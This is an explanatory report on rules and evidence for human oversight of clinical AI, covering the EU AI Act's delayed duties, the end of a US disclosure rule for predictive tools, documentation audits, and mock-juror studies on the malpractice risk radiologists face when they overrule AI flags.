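**Article 26** requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, make sure that any inputs they control are relevant and representative, and suspend use if the system may pose a serious risk.

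Suppose a provider states in the instructions for its chest X-ray program that the program is for adults and performs poorly on images from portable machines. A hospital could not use the program on children's X-rays. It would also need overseers who knew about the problem with portable machines and had the authority to overrule the program.

The Act requires that overseers be able to override a system, but this does not ensure that they do so in the right cases. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, bankers and recruiters knew that an AI discriminated and were free to reject its advice, but the advice still shifted their choices towards men.

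### When the European duties start

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. On 24 July 2026, the EU published an amending regulation that postponed both dates, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

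- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices

Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, specifies in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain all three articles.

Many systems will have longer to comply. According to Cooley, a provider can keep selling a model lawfully on the market before the relevant date without meeting the new duties, unless the provider significantly changes the design. A heart ultrasound program launched in early 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without the instructions that Article 13 describes, though it would still need the instructions for use that EU medical device law already requires. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the deadline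 is 2 August 2030.

The same regulation softened a general training duty that had applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now the Commission and member states must support efforts to build that knowledge. The duty in Article 26 to assign trained overseers remains, but it also applies only from the new dates.

### An American disclosure rule about to end

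The United States also has a rule on disclosing facts about predictive tools in electronic health records, such as sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores. The rule ends on 28 December 2026. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health-record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

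Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to make 31 facts, called source attributes, available for each predictive tool they supply with it. This disclosure, which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label, covers the tool's intended use, patients and users, its known risks, its training data and the process for external validation (testing the tool on data from a different source). The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, also lists who paid for the tool, whether it uses demographic data and what it should not be used for. The regulation, quoted in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), requires plain language and an explicit notice when certain facts are unavailable.

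The new rule, HTI-5, removes all the source attributes, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). It also ends developers' duty to assess and manage the risks of their predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC acted partly because developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information. Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) adds two other reasons that ONC gave: compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules.

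Low use by clinicians is a weak argument against the label, because the developers who reported it bear the cost of producing the label and clinicians were not its only readers. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the label's actual readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. The regulation required access only for "a limited set of identified users". A committee that reads the label once and rejects an unsuitable tool could protect every patient in the hospital, even if no doctor ever opened the label. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements as they were.

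Clinical software can stay outside FDA device regulation only if it supports independent review, so its provider still has a reason to disclose its inputs, data and validation. Nonalgorithmic therefore slightly overstates the change when it argues that only the nondiscrimination rule now remains at the federal level for tools outside the FDA's device review. But the provider itself judges whether its software supports independent review, and a hospital that wants the full list will have to put it in the purchase contract.

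The three sets of rules ask for similar background information but differ on the individual case:

| | FDA guidance for exempt software | EU AI Act, Article 13 | US health-record rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Recommended way to qualify for the exemption | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Ends 28 December 2026 |
| Purpose and measured performance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Development data | Yes | Where appropriate | Yes |
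| Known risks or limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing or unexpected inputs for this patient | Yes | Not specifically | No |

### How much providers disclose

In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) compared the documents for 12 predictive models from Epic, a large American supplier of health record systems, with 220 items that published guidelines recommend reporting. The median document contained 39% of the items that applied to it. The audit took place before the American disclosure rule took effect, so it does not show how well developers complied, but it suggests that a large vendor left out much of the recommended information without such a rule.

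*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined the public information about 14 radiology products approved for sale in Europe. It scored each product on 55 questions about its development, testing, ethics and limits. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The main gaps included information about training data and limits on use. Hospitals that buy these products may receive fuller instructions than the public can see, so the audit shows how hard it is to compare products before buying one, but not what the radiologists who used them knew.

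Completeness is also a limited measure, because a document could answer every question on an auditor's list and still put the one failure that matters to a doctor where the doctor could miss it. Neither audit tested whether readers could find or understand what they needed.

### Do instructions improve decisions?

There is very little evidence on this, and the best of it comes from people without medical training. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short statements about where an AI tended to do well or badly. Their 225 participants classified hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. The statements could raise accuracy by helping people recognise the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was better than they were. By contrast, an overall accuracy figure barely helped in the experiment by Behzad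 and colleagues. These results suggest that instructions should describe particular failures users can recognise in the case at hand.

Practice may matter as much as written instructions. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a short training course built around the kinds of cases in which people trusted an AI too much or too little. Users practised on examples, received feedback and learned a written rule for each kind of case. The course raised accuracy by about 5% when users had to spot traffic lights in blurry images, but had no clear effect when they answered multiple-choice questions with help from ChatGPT. People who saw recommendations about when to trust the AI, but had not taken the course, did worse. A manual without training could have the same problem, though an experiment with traffic lights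 is weak evidence about radiologists.

A hospital can also learn about a system by recording what its own staff do with the output. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. This means the clinicians approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). This does not prove that the AI was wrong each time, because the clinicians may have had more information or made mistakes of their own. But it gives investigators cases to examine, and documents written before the pilot could not have included this information.

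Researchers could test whether instructions work by repeating Jabbour's chest X-ray experiment and having half the clinicians first read that the model rates pneumonia as highly likely in every patient aged 80 or over. If the warning worked, these clinicians would reject more of the false pneumonia diagnoses in older patients and still accept the correct ones. If it only made them suspicious, they would also miss more real pneumonia. Another group could practise on a few such patients first, to show whether reading the warning is enough.

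## Mock malpractice trials: the legal risk of overruling an AI

A doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong may have to defend the decision in court. To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused them harm. Other legal systems have similar requirements. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* lists those in Romania as fault, harm and a clear causal link between the radiologist's actions and the harm.

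Missing a tumour is not always negligent, because even competent radiologists miss some. But *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that it is difficult to persuade jurors to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it for themselves.

An AI flag makes the radiologist's legal position worse, because it suggests that the abnormality was detectable and that the radiologist had a warning. Some hospitals store AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a lawyer could show jurors the mark that the radiologist rejected. The mark doesn't prove negligence, though. Software may pick up a pattern that people can't see, and if many of its flags are false alarms, competent radiologists will often overrule it.

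### A missed diagnosis with and without AI

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how much a rejected flag matters in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. They recruited 1,334 American adults as mock jurors. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 about one who missed a lung cancer. The first patient suffered irreversible brain damage and the second died. The jurors answered only one question, "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff.

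Each juror read one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the plaintiff in each:

| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
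| AI caught it, with its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Support for the plaintiff rose by 16.6 percentage points in the first case and 13.5 in the second when an AI had caught the abnormality, but didn't change significantly in either case when the AI had missed it. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. This explains the harsher verdicts, but jurors with that much faith in AI might also be expected to excuse a radiologist for missing something the AI missed. Perhaps they thought the radiologist had ignored a warning, in which case their belief in the AI's accuracy would matter less.

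### What the error rates mean

The two error rates answer different questions. The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's flags that are false alarms. The false omission rate is the share of the scans it clears that do contain the abnormality. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, 59 of which show bleeding:

- It flags 100 scans, and 50 of them show bleeding. The false discovery rate is 50/100, or 50%.
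- It clears 900 scans, and 9 of them show bleeding. The false omission rate is 9/900, or 1%.

Bernstein's team gave jurors these same two rates, 50% when the AI had caught the abnormality and 1% when it had missed it. In the brain bleed case, giving the 50% rate cut support for the plaintiff from 72.9% to 48.8%, which removed the whole penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Giving the 1% rate cut support from 50.0% to 34.0%. The changes were smaller in the lung cancer case, and with about 136 jurors per version they could be due to chance. The researchers suggest jurors may have seen the two diseases and their outcomes as differing in severity.

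It is less clear that a 50% false discovery rate should reassure a juror. The AI in the example is fairly accurate. It finds 50 of 59 bleeds and correctly clears 891 of the 941 scans without one. Its flag raises the chance of bleeding from about 6% to 50%, which is a strong reason to look at the scan again. But a radiologist can reject a flag without being careless, since half of all flags are wrong.

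Lawyers would probably also argue about which figure to use, because the same AI has a higher false discovery rate in a hospital where fewer patients have bleeding. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want figures from the hospital where the scan took place, but many hospitals may not have collected any.

### One reading or two

In a second study, published in Nature Health in March 2026, the same group tested whether the order of work affects blame. In the mock case, a 50-year-old patient arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors ordered a CT scan to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed worse. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. Doctors gave the drug, and it caused irreversible damage.

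The researchers randomly assigned 282 mock jurors to one of two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and again after seeing the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff after a single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two, a difference of 21.8 points with a margin of error of about 11. The rate after two readings was close to the 56.3% that the earlier study had found without any AI.

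The two versions differed in both the number and the order of readings, so it is unclear which difference persuaded jurors. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that two readings look deliberate, while a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. The second claim is hard to accept, because the radiologist who read the scan only once contradicted the machine. A version in which the radiologist saw the flag and then read the scan twice would show whether the unaided first reading matters.

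Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that reading scans twice may take longer. The extra work could be considerable if radiologists reread every scan, but it may be small if they look again only when the AI contradicts them. In the German breast screening study, the safety net prompted a second look at under 1% of scans. Either way, the AI could no longer save time on the first reading. Bernstein and colleagues expect the second reading to improve accuracy by reducing automation bias, though trials found no clear overall gain from asking for the doctor's judgement before showing the AI's advice rather than after.

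### What the mock trials leave out

Mock jurors decide with much less information than real ones. *Jury Awards $7.8 Million to Family of Oregon Woman* (Head Topics) describes an 11-day trial over a missed lung cancer, in a case that did not involve AI. The defence argued that the radiologist had acted competently, and the jury also had to consider whether an earlier diagnosis could have saved the patient. Bernstein's jurors read a short account and judged only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, not whether the mistake caused the harm or how much money the patient should receive.

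The mock jurors also answered alone, and deliberation could shrink or magnify the effect. If 12-person juries were drawn at random from each group in the 2026 study, at least seven jurors would initially favour the plaintiff in about 47% of juries when the radiologist had read the scan twice, and in about 94% when the radiologist had read it once. If the initial majority usually prevailed, reading the scan twice rather than once would affect verdicts much more than the 22-point difference suggests. But a juror who understood how often the AI was wrong could persuade the others to be lenient.

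Most malpractice cases settle before a verdict, but the results could still matter because both sides base a settlement partly on what they expect a jury to do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the 2026 study, makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

The biggest gap in these studies is that every radiologist was wrong and every patient was harmed, whereas many real overrides turn out well. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, consultant radiologists disagreed with an AI in 319 readings. In 157 of them, the AI had caught a cancer that the consultant missed, as in the mock trials, and in another 79 the consultant had correctly dismissed a false alarm. The results were very different in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture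 detection in children*, which tested an AI on children with brittle bones. The majority of radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times. They were right 76 times and missed a fracture that the AI found only three times.

A patient has no reason to sue over a false alarm that a radiologist correctly dismissed, so a court sees a rejected flag only when rejecting it was a mistake. Jurors who hear nothing about the correctly dismissed flags may overestimate how reliable flags are. The false discovery rate is useful to them because it also counts the false alarms that never reach court.

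### Doctors who follow wrong advice

These studies come closest to testing the opposite case in the version where the AI also missed the abnormality. Jurors were no harsher on that radiologist than on one who worked without AI, and in the brain bleed case they were much more lenient once they knew how rarely the AI missed a bleed. But this radiologist may have reached the wrong conclusion independently. This version also doesn't cover a doctor who accepts a false alarm and harms a healthy patient with unnecessary treatment.

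In other experiments with mock jurors, Tobia and colleagues studied AI advice in precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual patient. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* quotes their conclusion that the jury pool is "surprisingly favorable" to this use of AI. The finding contradicted legal scholars who had expected liability to discourage doctors from using AI this way.

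There are few real cases to compare with these results. Two American lawsuits involve patients who had strokes after sinus operations. Their surgeons used TruDi, a navigation system with AI features that shows where the instruments are inside the head. One patient alleges that it gave the surgeon the wrong position. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, the company that owns the manufacturer says there is no evidence linking the AI to the injuries. In September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected the manufacturer's petition over the disclosure of redacted documents, but it did not address whether the system was at fault.

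In an earlier Alabama case involving a death and a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the tool's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Contracts like this could make the doctor the main target of a lawsuit even when the software was wrong.

### Pressure to accept flags

If jurors punish mistaken overrides more than mistaken agreement, a radiologist who thinks an AI flag is probably false still has a legal reason to act on it. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Ordering another scan protects the radiologist, but it worries the patient, and somebody else usually pays for it.

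In a 2024 survey reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Medical professional liability premiums rise for 7th straight year*, 1.8% of American physicians said a patient had sued them in the past year, and 28.7% said it had happened at some point in their career. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that diagnostic error features in 71.3% of claims against radiologists, compared with 27.6% of claims in other specialties, and that the average payment in radiology cases from 2010 to 2025 was $344,197.

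Defensive medicine is ordering tests mainly to avoid a lawsuit. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), Bernstein describes an increase in it as a concern, but the mock trials did not observe doctors at work, so they can't show whether this is happening. The evidence from doctors is indirect. Cardiologists surveyed about disagreements with AI most often said they would order more tests, but only some mentioned liability.

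The chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues comes closer. The radiologists sent 5.5 percentage points more of the falsely flagged X-rays for a CT scan when they believed the AI's results would be kept on file than when they believed they would be deleted, as one would expect if they worried about leaving a record of a rejected flag. But with so few radiologists and only eight such X-rays, the difference amounts to two or three readings, and nobody could have sued over an experiment. Most of the increase in CT referrals over reading without AI also occurred when the radiologists expected the results to be deleted. A better test would compare how often false alarms lead to follow-up scans at hospitals that store AI flags and at hospitals that don't.

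### The American Medical Association's proposal

In a survey by the AMA (2026), clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory actions that physicians said would build their trust in AI. On 9 November 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy on AI liability. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will seek laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. It also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

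Bettelheim also reports that, under the policy, hospitals, insurers and other organisations should be responsible for harm from tools they require doctors to use. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. These disclosures could give courts the kind of error rates that made Bernstein's jurors more lenient. The AMA gives the example of software that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, when the physician may be unable to check what data it used.

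The AMA wants doctors to keep some responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA's October issue brief gives physicians, developers and health organisations distinct duties. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can make the customer cover the vendor's legal losses.

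The case for vendor liability is strong when the software is wrong and the doctor could not have known, but much weaker when the doctor rejects correct advice. In the brain bleed case, the AI worked, so the patient could not blame a defective product. If the law also protected the radiologist for declining the recommendation, however carelessly, the patient might have nobody to sue.

The AMA's own principles support leaving some responsibility with the doctor. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the AMA's framework for AI that performs clinical functions assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A radiologist who can overrule the software and look at the scan again has a good deal of all four. The threat of a lawsuit also gives doctors a reason to check flags properly,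 and patients may value that check. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* cites polling in which more adults were open to AI in health care if a human did the final review.

Malpractice law already allows a doctor to be wrong after taking reasonable care, so a narrower reform could help jurors recognise that care when the AI disagreed with the doctor. Courts could hear evidence of the system's error rates, and the law could protect doctors who recorded their own reading and their reason for rejecting the AI's flag. A doctor who dismissed the flag without checking it would remain liable.
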